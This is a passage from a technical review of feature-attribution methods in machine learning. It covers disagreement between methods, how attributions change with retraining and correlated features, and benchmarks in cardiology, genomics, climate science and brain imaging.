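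Khasanova and Tetko also suggest that low accuracy explains the inconsistencies that Hartog and colleagues found, and they report the performance of those earlier models as 0.64 to 0.72. These figures match the models' accuracies, not their ROC-AUC values, which were mostly between 0.69 and 0.80. One of the models reached a ROC-AUC of 0.86, yet its scores varied more between strings of the same molecule. Low accuracy may explain some of the disagreement between methods, but it does not explain why the same method gives different scores for CCO and OCC.

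Attribution methods can disagree even when the model is accurate. In *Comparing Explanations of Molecular Machine Learning Models Generated with Different Methods*, Lamens and Bajorath (2025) compared two ways of calculating Shapley values, one that works with any model and one designed for the particular type of model. They found little agreement between the two on highly accurate predictions of whether compounds are active against various targets.

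### Error or a different question

Sarpong and Commey argue that it usually makes no sense to ask which of two conflicting attributions is correct, because each method defines importance differently. They trace many disagreements to choices about what it means for a variable to be absent, which baseline to use, which path to follow from the baseline, how to alter the input, and what quantity to pass back through the network. *GRANITE* (2026) shows that interventional and conditional scores can disagree even about a variable $x_4$ that simply adds $2x_4$ to the prediction, if $x_4$ is correlated with another variable.

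The settings of a single method can matter as much. Schlegel and Hänsch (2026), in *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI*, studied a network that maps floods from satellite radar images. They replaced patches of an image and recorded how the prediction changed. Changing only the size and shape of the patches, or the values that replaced them, produced ambiguous and sometimes contradictory attribution maps. Replacement values are not neutral here either, because calm water appears dark in radar images and the network may classify a very dark patch as flooded.

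Attribution methods can disagree because of calculation errors as well as different definitions. If two programs estimate the same Shapley values with the same background data and get different results, at least one of them is wrong, perhaps because it used too few samples. In the drug study, GradientSHAP used baselines close to the zero baseline of Integrated Gradients, so a large gap between those two methods would suggest a numerical problem. Input times gradient can differ from both even when every calculation is exact. A single overlap figure for all four methods mixes these cases together, so reporting each pair separately would be more informative.

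Krishna and colleagues warn, as Schlegel and Hänsch note, that methods can agree and all be wrong. GradientSHAP and Integrated Gradients differed by only 0.0001 in Khasanova and Tetko's experiments, but the two methods carry out almost the same calculation, so a chemist should count their results as one piece of evidence instead of two.

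## Robustness to retraining when variables are correlated

Retraining a model can change its attribution scores even when the input, the attribution method and its settings stay the same. Most training involves chance. For example, a neural network starts from random weights, and many programs build each decision tree from a random part of the data. When two variables carry almost the same information, a model can predict about equally well with either, and chance may determine which one it relies on.

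### Two measurements of one tumour

Suppose a researcher wants to predict how fast tumours grow from their perimeter, $x_1$, and their area, $x_2$. Both measurements follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is $\rho$. The growth rate is the average of the two measurements plus random noise with variance 0.25. Consider all the models that divide a total weight of 1 between perimeter and area, and their mean squared errors:

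$$f_w(x) = w\,x_1 + (1 - w)\,x_2, \qquad L(f_w) = 0.25 + 2(1 - \rho)\left(w - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2$$

The best model gives both measurements equal weight and has an error of 0.25. If $\rho = 0.98$, a model that uses only the perimeter or only the area has an error of 0.26. Few researchers could choose between these three models based on accuracy.

The Rashomon set contains every model in a class $\mathcal{F}$ whose error is within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ of the lowest error in the class, $L^*$:

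$$R_\varepsilon = \{f \in \mathcal{F} : L(f) \le L^* + \varepsilon\}$$

The statistician Leo Breiman introduced the name in 2001, after the film *Rashomon*, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\rho = 0.98$, the set includes every weight $w$ from 0 to 1. For a tumour with both measurements at 1 and a baseline of zeros, Integrated Gradients and interventional Shapley values both give the attributions $(w, 1 - w)$. Models of nearly equal accuracy can therefore have attributions of $(1, 0)$, $(½, ½)$ or $(0, 1)$.

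At $\rho = 0.5$ the same tolerance allows only weights from 0.4 to 0.6. Even with no correlation at all, weights from 0.43 to 0.57 remain, so the order of two equally important variables can reverse without any correlation. What correlation adds is a much wider swing in the scores. (Conditional Shapley values, which share credit between correlated variables, would stay between 0.49 and 0.51 at $\rho = 0.98$, although their order could still reverse.)

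### The Attribution Impossibility

In May 2026, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that a ranking of correlated variables cannot have three attractive properties at once. They write $\varphi_j(f)$ for the overall importance of variable $j$ in model $f$, usually its average absolute SHAP score, and define the properties as follows:

- A ranking is faithful to a model $f$ if it places $j$ above $k$ whenever $\varphi_j(f) > \varphi_k(f)$.
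- A ranking is stable if it is the same for every model.
- A ranking is complete if it places one variable above the other in every pair, with no ties.

"Faithful" has a narrower meaning here than in most of the literature. We take the scores as given, so a ranking can be faithful even if the scores describe the model badly. "Complete" is unrelated to the completeness property of Integrated Gradients, which concerns whether scores add up.

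The proof needs one premise, the Rashomon property, which holds if, for every pair of variables $j$ and $k$ in a correlated group, one model gives $j$ the higher score and another gives $k$ the higher score. Suppose a ranking is faithful, stable and complete. Because it is complete, it must rank either perimeter or area above the other, say perimeter above area. Because it is stable, it must do so for every model. But some model gives area the higher score, and a ranking faithful to that model must put area above perimeter. This is a contradiction, so no such ranking exists.

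Caraker and colleagues concede in an appendix that this makes the result "trivially impossible" to avoid once models disagree. The more interesting question is when the Rashomon property holds. They argue that it must hold if two variables are interchangeable, meaning that swapping them leaves the data's distribution unchanged, and if the training procedure treats them alike. For every possible model, training is then equally likely to produce one with the two scores swapped, so each order comes up half the time. The argument also requires that the two scores almost never tie exactly, which they justify only informally.

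Real variables are seldom perfectly interchangeable. The team trained 50 models on a well-known set of breast cancer measurements with XGBoost, a program that combines many decision trees. Two of the measurements, "worst perimeter" and "worst area", have a correlation of 0.98, and their order had a flip rate of 48%, close to the 50% expected by chance. Mean area and mean concave points have a correlation of 0.82, but their flip rate was only 2% because one was clearly more important. In data on 32,581 loans, no correlated pair was unstable. The borrower's age and the length of the credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but age contributed about three times as much as credit history length.

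The paper's experiments conflict on how much more important one of two correlated variables must be for their ranking to stay the same after retraining. At a correlation of 0.9, the flip rate for variables whose true effects differ by 0.2 is 48% in one set of results and zero in another.

### What Lean checked and what the axioms assume

Caraker and colleagues wrote their theory in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. It contains 305 theorems and lemmas built on 16 axioms. The impossibility theorem uses none of these axioms. Its only premise is the Rashomon property, so it applies to any kind of model that has the property. While working in Lean, the team also found two contradictions in their earlier axioms.

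Other results depend on assumptions about gradient boosting, the technique behind XGBoost. A boosted model adds decision trees one at a time, and each new tree learns to correct the errors left by the earlier ones. If the first tree splits the tumours by perimeter, it removes part of the signal that perimeter and area share. The axioms state that over $T$ rounds the variable chosen first receives $T/(2 - \rho^2)$ splits and each of its correlated partners receives $(1 - \rho^2)T/(2 - \rho^2)$. They also state that a variable's score is proportional to its number of splits. Dividing one count by the other gives

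$$\frac{\varphi_{\text{first}}}{\varphi_{\text{other}}} = \frac{1}{1 - \rho^2}$$

At $\rho = 0.9$ this is $1/0.19$, or about 5.3. Lean confirms that the ratio follows from the axioms, but whether real boosted trees obey them is a matter for experiment. The team trained 100-tree models on artificial data and measured the ratio of split counts:

| | $\rho = 0.5$ | $\rho = 0.7$ | $\rho = 0.9$ | $\rho = 0.95$ |
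|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | 1.33 | 1.96 | 5.26 | 10.26 |
| Trees of depth 1 | 1.32 | 1.42 | 1.99 | 2.16 |
| Trees of depth 3 | 1.26 | 1.24 | 1.30 | 1.32 |
| Trees of depth 6 | 1.67 | 1.74 | 1.90 | 2.03 |
| Trees of depth 10 | 2.25 | 2.28 | 2.49 | 2.62 |

At $\rho = 0.9$ the formula predicts a ratio two to four times too high. With deep trees the ratio was already 2.2 at $\rho = 0.3$, so most of the imbalance there has little to do with correlation. A corrected formula, $1/(1 - \alpha\rho^2)$, accounts for a single split capturing only part of a variable's signal. With $\alpha = 0.6$ it gives 1.95 for $\rho = 0.9$, close to the measured value for depth 1. The team describes these ratios as order-of-magnitude predictions.

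The mechanism behind the formula is better supported than the formula itself. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*, studied groups of five equally important, correlated variables. As they added trees to a single model, the top variable's share of its group's importance kept growing. When they spread the same number of trees over independently trained models and averaged the scores, that share did not grow. They also compared rankings of 50 variables across repeated runs at $\rho = 0.9$. The average rank correlation was 0.938 for one very large model of about 15,000 trees, 0.958 for the best of 30 tuned models and 0.977 for averages over independent models. The large model also made clearly worse predictions than the others, which weakens the comparison with it.

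### How often rankings change

To find out how common the problem is, Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public datasets. They trained 20 XGBoost models on each dataset, using different random seeds, and examined every pair of variables with a correlation above 0.5. A dataset counted as unstable if, for at least one such pair, more than 10% of the models disagreed with the majority about which variable ranked higher. By this standard, 52 datasets (68%) were unstable. The share was 93% among datasets with 20 or more variables and 35% among those with fewer.

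The paper calls 68% a conservative lower bound because, with 20 models, a pair exactly at the 10% threshold would be detected only about a third of the time. But one pair is enough to label a whole dataset unstable, which pushes the figure up. A pair with a true rate of 5% crosses the threshold 7.5% of the time, so a dataset with 20 such independent pairs would have a 79% chance of being labeled unstable. Datasets with many variables have many pairs, which may explain part of the difference between 93% and 35%.

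The survey also counted swaps between variables near the bottom of the ranking, so it suggests only that two correlated variables often change places somewhere in the ranking. It did not measure whether the most important feature changes, although the paper's introduction describes the 68% as datasets in which this happens.

Neural networks may be less stable than boosted trees. On the breast cancer data, 87% of all variable pairs had flip rates above 10% across 20 networks, compared with 37% for XGBoost. Sampling noise in the SHAP estimates explains little of the networks' instability. When the team kept one network and recalculated its scores 20 times with different background data, only 11% of pairs had flip rates above 10%.

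Scores for individual cases change too. In simulated loan applications with five correlated kinds of income, 43% of rejected applicants had a different main reason for rejection depending on which of 25 models produced the explanation.

### Averaging over many models

The proposed remedy, DASH (Diversified Aggregation of SHAP), is to train many models independently, average their SHAP scores and report a tie where the averages do not separate two variables. The full version also varies the training settings and selects models that use different variables, but averaging over random seeds alone gave equally stable rankings on the artificial data.

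The number of models needed depends on how close two variables are. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between their average scores over all the models that the training procedure could produce, and let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of that difference from one model to the next. Averaging over $M$ independent models reduces the standard deviation to $\sigma/\sqrt{M}$. If the differences are roughly normal, the average puts the variables in the wrong order with probability

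$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Delta\sqrt{M}}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. To keep this at 5% or less, $\Delta\sqrt{M}/\sigma$ must be at least 1.645, and squaring gives

$$M \ge 2.71\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

For $\Delta = 0.2\sigma$ this is $2.71/0.04 = 67.75$, so the team would need 68 models.

| Gap between the variables | Chance that one model has the order wrong | Models needed for 5% |
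|---|---|---|
| $\Delta = \sigma$ | 16% | 3 |
| $\Delta = 0.5\sigma$ | 31% | 11 |
| $\Delta = 0.2\sigma$ | 42% | 68 |
| $\Delta = 0.1\sigma$ | 46% | 271 |

"Wrong" here means different from the order of the long-run averages, which may not be the order of importance in nature.

In tests on artificial data with $\rho = 0.9$, averaging over 25 models reduced the flip rate within correlated groups from 18.7% to 3.7%. Resampling the data used to explain a single model left the rate at 18.8%, because the model stayed the same. Worst perimeter and worst area in the breast cancer data are harder to separate. Their gap is about $0.15\sigma$, so about 120 models are needed according to the formula, and averages over 25 models still had a flip rate of 30%. The paper reports a rate of zero for averages over 50 models, but the team had trained only 50 in all. If each average used 50 different models,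 only one average was possible, so the rate had to be zero.

Exact ties almost never occur, so a team has to decide how close two variables must be to count as tied. Caraker and colleagues recommend dividing the average difference by its standard error, $\hat\sigma/\sqrt{M}$, and reporting a tie if the result is below 1.96. With a gap of $0.2\sigma$ and 68 models, the typical result is 1.65, so the test would declare a tie about 62% of the time, even though the average difference ranks the two variables correctly 95% of the time. With 400 models, the typical result is 4, and the test would rarely declare a tie. A reported tie may therefore mean that two variables are interchangeable, or only that the team trained too few models to tell them apart. The team could avoid this ambiguity by deciding beforehand how small a gap it would treat as unimportant.

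### What the average leaves out

Attribution scores averaged over several models may not match the scores of any one of them. Suppose half the models in the tumour example use only perimeter and half use only area. The averaged scores are (½,½), but each model's own scores are either (1,0) or (0,1). If a hospital uses one of the perimeter models, a perimeter measurement one unit too high raises the prediction by one unit, not half a unit. A developer looking for the cause of a bad prediction therefore needs the scores of the model in use, (1,0).

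One solution is to use the average of the models' predictions as well as the average of their scores. The Shapley formula only adds and subtracts model outputs, so if every model has the same background data, the average of their signed scores equals the score for the combined model. This is no longer true if the researcher takes absolute values before averaging. *First-Mover Bias* averages the signed scores, while *The Attribution Impossibility* averages absolute ones. A variable with a score of 1 in one model and −1 in another would average 0 by the first method and 1 by the second.

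Reporting ties also means giving up the full ranking. Five tied variables could be in any of 120 orders, and a laboratory that can test only one of them gets no help in choosing. Caraker and colleagues reply that the missing order would have changed with the next random seed. They recommend reporting the group's total score, which can be stable even when the split among its variables is not. For the tumour with both measurements at 1, the scores add up to 1 whatever the weight $w$.

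They also claim that every method must either follow a single model, which makes it unstable, or average across models and report ties. This applies only to methods that output one definite ranking. A researcher can instead report that perimeter ranked above area in, say, 52% of models, which shows both the near-tie and the slight lead.

### Ninety networks for reading heartbeats

A study of electrocardiograms shows how much attributions can change between accurate medical models. For *Signal or noise?*, Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues (2026) collected 873,710 recordings of the heart's electrical activity from 192,257 patients in Utrecht. Each recording was a single representative heartbeat, measured in eight leads, or directions across the body. For each of nine findings, such as atrial fibrillation, the team trained the same type of network ten times on the same data, changing only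 the random starting weights. For every finding, the ten networks had an average ROC-AUC above 0.95.

The team then applied 12 attribution methods to recordings from 250 other patients and compared the maps that networks with different seeds gave for the same heartbeat. The average correlation was 0.52, so one map accounts for only about 27% of the variance in another. (The averages for individual findings run from 0.54 to 0.62, so the overall figure should be slightly higher.) Correlations ranged from 0.29 for Guided GradCAM to 0.82 for SmoothGrad. Even for a normal heart rhythm, where only a few parts of the beat should matter, the average was 0.57.

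Arends and colleagues suspect that different starting weights lead to different but equally valid ways of solving the task. They did not test whether correlated inputs are the reason, but the correlations seem likely to contribute. Neighbouring points in a heartbeat are similar and all eight leads record the same event, so a network can find the same information in many places.

Part of SmoothGrad's high correlation may come from the shape of the heartbeat or the design of the network instead of anything the network learned. When the team replaced the weights of one network with random ones, the SmoothGrad map still somewhat resembled the original. So did the maps from the plain gradient and guided backpropagation, so part of their stability may have the same source.

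SmoothGrad did best, however, when the team disturbed the 30% of data points with the highest scores. The network's ROC-AUC fell to about 0.50, which is chance, with SmoothGrad's scores, compared with 0.92 with GradCAM's. The disturbance included random noise, and SmoothGrad uses noisy inputs, so this test probably favours it. SmoothGrad came last in Kiourti and colleagues' fidelity test.

### Which kind of randomness matters

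Starting weights are only one source of chance. Training programs also shuffle the examples, and many use dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) separated these sources in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*. For each of five datasets, they trained groups of 100 networks in which only the starting weights, only the order of examples or only the dropout pattern varied, and another group in which all three varied. They kept the networks whose accuracy was within a small margin of the best in the group. Then they took pairs of these networks that made the same prediction for the same input and measured how many of the highest-scoring features each pair shared.

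On the three tabular datasets, which included acoustic measurements of spoken letters, changing the starting weights generally produced the least overlap. The sources differed less on the two image datasets. The reason is uncertain because the team used different kinds of network for tables and images.

The number of near-optimal models was a poor indicator of how much they disagreed, so a large Rashomon set can consist of models that behave similarly. For the spoken letters, with training batches of 32 examples, the standard deviation of accuracy was about 1.6 percentage points across starting weights and 0.9 across dropout patterns. Fewer networks were therefore close to the best one when the starting weights varied than when the dropout patterns did, but those networks tended to disagree more in both their predictions and their attributions.

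These comparisons are limited because Apicella and colleagues used the same seed whenever they held the starting weights fixed. All the networks in the shuffling and dropout groups therefore started from the same weights, and they may have stayed similar for that reason alone. The groups also contain only models that ordinary training reached, and the full Rashomon set could include very different ones.

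Fixing the seed produces the same attribution every time but hides how much the attribution depends on the seed. Apicella and colleagues advise training several models and reporting the spread alongside any averaged attribution, for example the standard deviation of each score or how often each feature appears near the top of the ranking.

The choice of data adds variation that retraining with new seeds does not reveal. Caraker and colleagues trained models on seven artificial samples with seven seeds each. Their averaging method cut the variation due to seeds by 86% but that due to the sample by only 31%, and the sample then accounted for 74% of the remaining variation. An averaged ranking from one group of patients can therefore be highly repeatable across seeds and still change when researchers recruit another group. *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?* (2025) covers part of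 this variation by training on 100 random splits of the same data and measuring the stability of the predictions and importance scores. Random splits share many cases, so they probably understate how much a new sample would change the results.

### Stable scores can still be wrong

An attribution can come out the same every time without being true, for example when the training procedure has no randomness. XGBoost gives identical models for every seed if the user turns off random sampling of rows and variables, so all 50 rankings in one of Caraker and colleagues' tests agreed perfectly. When the team kept the seed fixed and trained on different 80% samples of the rows, they found alternative models that changing the seed could not produce, and 45 pairs of variables had unstable orders.

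A whole Rashomon set can also share one bias. Suppose the activity of an enzyme causes a disease, and a bystander protein rises and falls with the enzyme but has no effect. Let $c$ be the enzyme's true activity, with variance 1, and let the severity of the disease equal $c$. The laboratory measures the enzyme poorly and the bystander tracks it well:

$$x_1 = c + e_1, \quad \text{Var}(e_1) = 1, \qquad x_2 = c + e_2, \quad \text{Var}(e_2) = 0.25$$

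If all the variables are normally distributed and the errors are independent, the best prediction is $\tfrac{1}{6}x_1 + \tfrac{2}{3}x_2$. The bystander gets four times the enzyme's weight because it is less noisy. This model has a mean squared error of 0.17, whereas any linear model that weights the two variables equally has an error of at least 0.24. Every accurate linear model therefore gives the bystander more weight, whichever seed the researcher uses.

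Averaging cannot correct this. If a score misses the quantity a scientist cares about by $b$ on average and varies between models with standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected squared error of an average over $M$ models is

$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{M}$$

If a researcher reads the bystander's weight as a causal effect, the bias is $b = \tfrac{2}{3}$, because the true effect is zero. With $\sigma = 0.2$, the expected squared error is 0.484 for one model and 0.446 for the average of 25. Averaging more models would only make the researcher more confident in the wrong conclusion. The hum in the microphone example has the same problem. Every nearly optimal model subtracts it, so its misleading negative score is stable.

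The artificial data in *First-Mover Bias* cannot show that averaging brings scores closer to the truth either. Averaging raised an "accuracy" measure from 0.978 to 0.988, but Caraker and colleagues defined the correct answer as equal credit within each correlated group, which averaging tends to produce. They acknowledge this and attribute the accuracy gain to equal sharing.

Instability is more informative than stability here. If perimeter and area keep swapping ranks among equally accurate models, the data and the training procedure give little reason to prefer either one, and a claim that perimeter matters more needs other support. Agreement between seeds removes that objection without establishing the claim. A different kind of model could reveal a bias specific to boosted trees, but in the enzyme example it would also give the bystander more weight. Measuring the enzyme more precisely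 would shift weight towards the enzyme, and knocking down the bystander would show that it is only a bystander, as with a passenger gene.

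## Frameworks that score several criteria together

An attribution method can do well on one criterion and badly on another. SmoothGrad, for example, gave the most repeatable maps for the heartbeat networks but came last for fidelity in Kiourti and colleagues' tests on images. A scientist choosing a method therefore needs several test results and a way to weigh them. Some frameworks run many tests on the same set of methods. A few also combine the results into a single score, which makes the choice easier but hides how much each test counts.

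### Predicting the decade from a temperature map

An early framework of this kind comes from climate science. *Finding the right XAI method* (Bommer, Kretschmer and colleagues, 2023) reuses a task from Labe and Barnes, who had trained a network to estimate the decade from a map of one year's average temperatures. (XAI is short for explainable AI.) The maps, each with 13,680 grid cells, come from 40 runs of a climate simulation covering 1920 to 2080. All the runs have the same outside influences, such as greenhouse gases, but start from slightly different weather.

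The team trained two networks of similar accuracy. One was a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which receives the map as a list of temperatures with no information about which cells are neighbours. The other was a convolutional neural network (CNN), which scans the map through a small window to pick up local patterns. The team then tested attribution methods for five properties, with two tests per property.

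| Property | What a good method does |
|---|---|
| Robustness | Gives similar scores after a little noise enters the map |
| Faithfulness | Gives high scores to cells whose removal changes the prediction |
| Randomisation | Gives different scores when the network's weights change, or when the question is about another decade |
| Complexity | Concentrates the scores on a few cells |
| Localisation | Puts the highest scores in a region that researchers expect to matter |

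The raw results are hard to compare, because the best possible result is 1 on some tests and 0 on others. Bommer and colleagues therefore borrowed the skill score from weather forecasting. It measures how far a method's result $q$ has moved from the result of a random attribution, $q_r$, towards a perfect one:

$$S = \begin{cases} 1 - \dfrac{q}{q_r} & \text{if a perfect result is 0} \\[2ex] \dfrac{q - q_r}{1 - q_r} & \text{if a perfect result is 1} \end{cases}$$

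If a random map scores 0.5 on a noise test where 0 is perfect, and a method scores 0.05, the method's skill is 1 − 0.05/0.5 = 0.9. If a random map scores 0.33 on a test where 1 is perfect, and the method scores 0.60, its skill is (0.60 − 0.33)/(1 − 0.33), or about 0.40. A negative skill means the method did worse than random.

On the MLP, the methods differed little in robustness, with every skill score between 0.85 and 0.93. High scores are also easy to get, because a random attribution changes completely from one copy of a map to the next and almost any fixed calculation will beat it.

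The methods that scored best on faithfulness scored worse on randomisation. Input times gradient, Integrated Gradients and the basic LRP rule were the most faithful, with skill scores of up to 0.6. The gradient and three methods that average it over noisy inputs, noisy weights or both (SmoothGrad, NoiseGrad and FusionGrad) were less faithful. But their maps changed more when the network's weights were disturbed, as maps should if they depend on what the network has learned.

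Part of this trade-off follows from the definitions. The faithfulness tests remove cells and compare the effect with the cells' scores, which favors methods that estimate contributions over the gradient. On one of the two faithfulness tests, some gradient-type methods did worse than random.

Bommer and colleagues expected high localisation scores in the North Atlantic, where a patch of cooling is a recognised feature of climate change, but no method had a skill above 0.33 on either network. They suspect that they chose the region badly. A low score could mean that the method missed the region or that the network did not rely on it, so the test partly measures plausibility. The test is also slightly circular, because Labe and Barnes had used LRP to identify the North Atlantic as a key region, and an LRP rule did best on localisation for the MLP.

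Switching to the CNN changed many of the rankings. The LRP rule that passes on only positive contributions had the best localisation on the MLP but the second worst on the CNN. The patterns for faithfulness and randomisation held for both networks, while those for robustness, complexity and localisation did not. A ranking may therefore not hold for another network, even one with the same data and task and similar accuracy.

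Bommer and colleagues keep the five scores separate. They advise scientists to decide which properties their task requires, compute the skill scores for those properties, and then choose a method. For their own MLP, they wanted robustness, concise maps, faithfulness and sensitivity to the weights. They picked the basic LRP rule, which is weak on sensitivity to the weights, and suggested running SmoothGrad alongside it.

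The procedure does not fully resolve the disagreement that motivated it. For the simulated year 2068, LRP and DeepSHAP, a fast approximation of Shapley values, gave opposite signs to parts of the North Atlantic. DeepSHAP was also among the most faithful methods on the MLP and only slightly behind on robustness and randomisation, so the scores give little reason to believe one sign over the other.

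### Planted variants and decoys in the human genome

In *Benchmarking interpretability of deep learning for predictive genomics*, Reynolds and Pan (2025) planted artificial variants in real genetic data to create correct scores to compare with, which the climate team did not have. The data came from UK Biobank, a research database of about 500,000 people. Quality control left about 300,000 participants and over half a million genetic variants, which are places in the genome where people differ. Each input is the number of copies of the rarer version that a person carries (0, 1 or 2). The networks predicted height, adjusted for age and sex.

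Reynolds and Pan compared four attribution methods: the gradient (which they call Saliency), Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and GradientSHAP. Each also has a smoothed version, which applies SmoothGrad's averaging over noisy inputs. To rank the variants, they averaged the size of each variant's score over about 33,000 participants held out of training.

Reynolds and Pan planted 400 variants, 100 for each of four kinds of effect, and trained a network on the real and planted variants together. They also ran a standard association test, which fits a straight line between height and one variant at a time. The table gives each method's recall, which is the share of planted variants that it ranks in the top 1%, or 5,530 variants. A random ranking would have a recall of 0.01.

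| Planted effect | Gradient | Integrated Gradients | Smoothed Integrated Gradients | Association test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive: each copy adds the same amount | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Dominant: one copy does as much as two | 0.99 | 0.39 | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| Recessive: only two copies have an effect | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.00 |
| Epistatic: two variants matter in combination | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.00 |

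The association test also found all the additive variants, so perfect recall of them is not much of an achievement. For recessive variants, plain Integrated Gradients did no better than chance, and the smoothed version missed three quarters of them. Every method missed about four fifths of the epistatic variants. Extending the list to the top 10% raises recall to 0.44–0.56 for recessive variants and 0.28–0.35 for epistatic ones, but a random ranking would then reach 0.10.

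The association test scored zero on epistatic variants partly because Reynolds and Pan constructed each pair so that neither variant alone had more than a tiny correlation with height. A test that examines variants one at a time can detect almost nothing in such pairs.

As in the earlier benchmarks with a planted rule, low recall may also mean that the network never learned the effect. Reynolds and Pan could have checked this by changing the planted variants in the input and recording whether the predicted height changed.

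Smoothing raised recall by about 0.16 on average. Reynolds and Pan write in their discussion that recessive and epistatic variants gained most, but in the top 1% dominant variants gained most and epistatic recall barely changed. They credit smoothing with removing noise from the gradients, but their baseline suggests another explanation. It sets every variant to its most common genotype, so a participant who has that genotype gets an Integrated Gradients score of exactly zero for it.

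This can change how variants are ranked. Suppose the predicted height changes by 0.5 per copy of a rare variant, and 10% of participants are one copy away from the baseline. The variant's average Integrated Gradients score is then 0.05. A common variant with a slope of 0.2, for which half the participants are one copy away, scores 0.10. Integrated Gradients therefore ranks the common variant first, while the gradient ranks the rare one first. Both rankings are correct, because Integrated Gradients measures how much a variant contributes across the population and the gradient measures the effect of one more copy.

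Only 10% to 14% of participants carried each planted dominant variant. Adding noise moves every participant's inputs away from the baseline, which should bring the Integrated Gradients ranking closer to the gradient ranking. If this is the main reason for the improvement, smoothing has changed what the ranking measures more than it has reduced noise in it. Reynolds and Pan could test this by averaging only over participants who differ from the baseline.

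To measure precision, Reynolds and Pan trained another network on the real variants and an equal number of decoys. They made the decoys by shuffling the participants, so that each decoy is as common as the real variant it copies but belongs to the wrong people and cannot predict height. They assumed that useless real variants reach the top of the ranking about as often as decoys do:

$$\text{precision} = 1 - \frac{\text{decoys in the top } K}{\text{real variants in the top } K}$$

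The top 1% of this doubled set contains 11,703 variants. The gradient had a precision of 0.916, or about 10,795 real variants and 908 decoys. Smoothed Integrated Gradients had a precision of 0.849, and plain Integrated Gradients 0.768. In the top 20%, the gradient's precision fell to 0.36.

This measures association with height, not an effect on it, so a variant that doesn't affect height can count as a success if people inherit it together with one that does. Reynolds and Pan acknowledge that their decoys do not fully reproduce the correlations between variants. They mention knockoffs, artificial variables that preserve these correlations, as a better but slower alternative.

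The third test, consistency, measures how much the scores change when the network is retrained. Reynolds and Pan trained ten networks with different starting weights and orders of the data. For each variant, they divided the standard deviation of its score across the networks by the mean. The median result was 0.38 for the gradient, 0.43 for smoothed Integrated Gradients and 0.46 for plain Integrated Gradients, where lower is better. But the median covers all the variants, including the many with low scores, so it is weak evidence of whether the highest-ranked ones stay at the top.

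A caption in the paper's supplement contradicts this result by calling the gradient the most variable method. The values there are only around 0.0001, so they may be standard deviations not divided by the mean. If so, a method would look less stable simply because its scores were larger.

### Combining three results into one

Reynolds and Pan combine recall, precision and consistency into a composite score. Recall and precision run from 0 to 1 with 1 the best, but a low variability $x$ is better than a high one, so they first convert it to a stability score:

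$$s = 2^{-x/\tau}$$

Here $\tau$ is the median variability of the eight versions they tested, about 0.428. A method with exactly that variability gets a stability of 0.5, and each further increase by $\tau$ halves the score. The composite is the geometric mean:

$$C = \sqrt[3]{\text{recall} \times \text{precision} \times s}$$

A geometric mean penalises a very low result more than an ordinary average does, and a zero on any one test makes the composite score zero.

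| | Gradient | Smoothed Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Recall, top 1% | 0.5850 | 0.6100 |
| Precision, top 1% | 0.9159 | 0.8491 |
| Variability $x$ | 0.3829 | 0.4297 |
| Stability $s$ | 0.5378 | 0.4985 |
| Composite $C$ | 0.6605 | 0.6368 |

For the gradient, $0.5850 \times 0.9159 \times 0.5378 = 0.2882$, and the cube root is 0.6605. For smoothed Integrated Gradients, $0.6100 \times 0.8491 \times 0.4985 = 0.2582$, and the cube root is 0.6368. Both cube roots match the published values. The gradient has the highest composite of the eight versions.

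Smoothed Integrated Gradients has a lower composite score than the gradient but higher recall. It found 244 of the 400 planted variants, while the gradient found 234. Nearly all of the difference comes from recessive variants, of which Smoothed Integrated Gradients found 24 and the gradient found 15. A geneticist studying a recessive disease might reasonably prefer Smoothed Integrated Gradients, while a laboratory that can follow up only a few variants would care more about precision.

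The gradient can still lead when the three tests have unequal weights. If recall has a weight of $w$ and the other two tests share the rest equally, smoothed Integrated Gradients moves ahead only when $w$ exceeds about 0.64. The gradient also leads if recall and precision are calculated from the top 5% or 10% instead of the top 1%.

Random variation is a bigger concern. Recall comes from one trained network and precision from another, so it is unknown how much either would change with a new seed. The ten retrained networks contribute only to the stability score. The two methods differ by only ten planted variants in recall and 0.024 in the composite score, so their order could well change after retraining.

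A composite score also hides where a method fails. The overall recall of 0.61 averages near-perfect recall for additive and dominant variants with very poor recall for recessive and epistatic ones. Because $\tau$ depends on which methods are compared, a stability of 0.54 means only that the gradient was slightly less variable than the median of these eight methods, and readers can't compare it with a score from another study.

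### Comparing the metrics with radiologists' judgements

Another way to choose between metrics is to check which agree with outside evidence. *Establishing the robustness metric as a scalable proxy for clinical relevance* (2026), published in *Medical Image Analysis*, describes such a check for brain scans. The researchers applied eight attribution methods to several kinds of network, trained on two tasks with large sets of scans from UK Biobank and ADNI, a long-running study of Alzheimer's disease. They then examined seven metrics at three levels.

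At the first level, they compared the metrics with three kinds of clinical evidence: statistical maps of where brain tissue differs between people, associations with the volumes of brain regions, and expert radiologists' judgements. Many widely used metrics barely correlated with any of it. At the second level, they found that the type of network often influenced a metric more than the quality of the explanation did. The third level covered the computing resources required and the stability of the metrics themselves.

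Only one metric did well at all three levels. The researchers call it robustness, by which they mean the stability of explanations across random training initialisations, not across changes to the input. They recommend it as a stand-in for clinical validity because it needs no radiologists and can run on any number of scans.

A plausible reason why retraining stability works is that networks trained on the same scans probably rely on many of the same signs of ageing or disease. An attribution method that adds a lot of noise will hide these shared signs, so its maps will match neither each other nor the anatomy. Retraining stability would then measure the method's noise, which is useful for choosing among methods.

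That is not enough to show that a particular map is right. The clinical evidence shows where a good map should be bright, so agreement with it only makes a map plausible, and stable scores can share a bias, as in the enzyme example. Eight methods are also too few to estimate a correlation well, so other brain-imaging groups should repeat the comparison before using retraining stability as their only metric.

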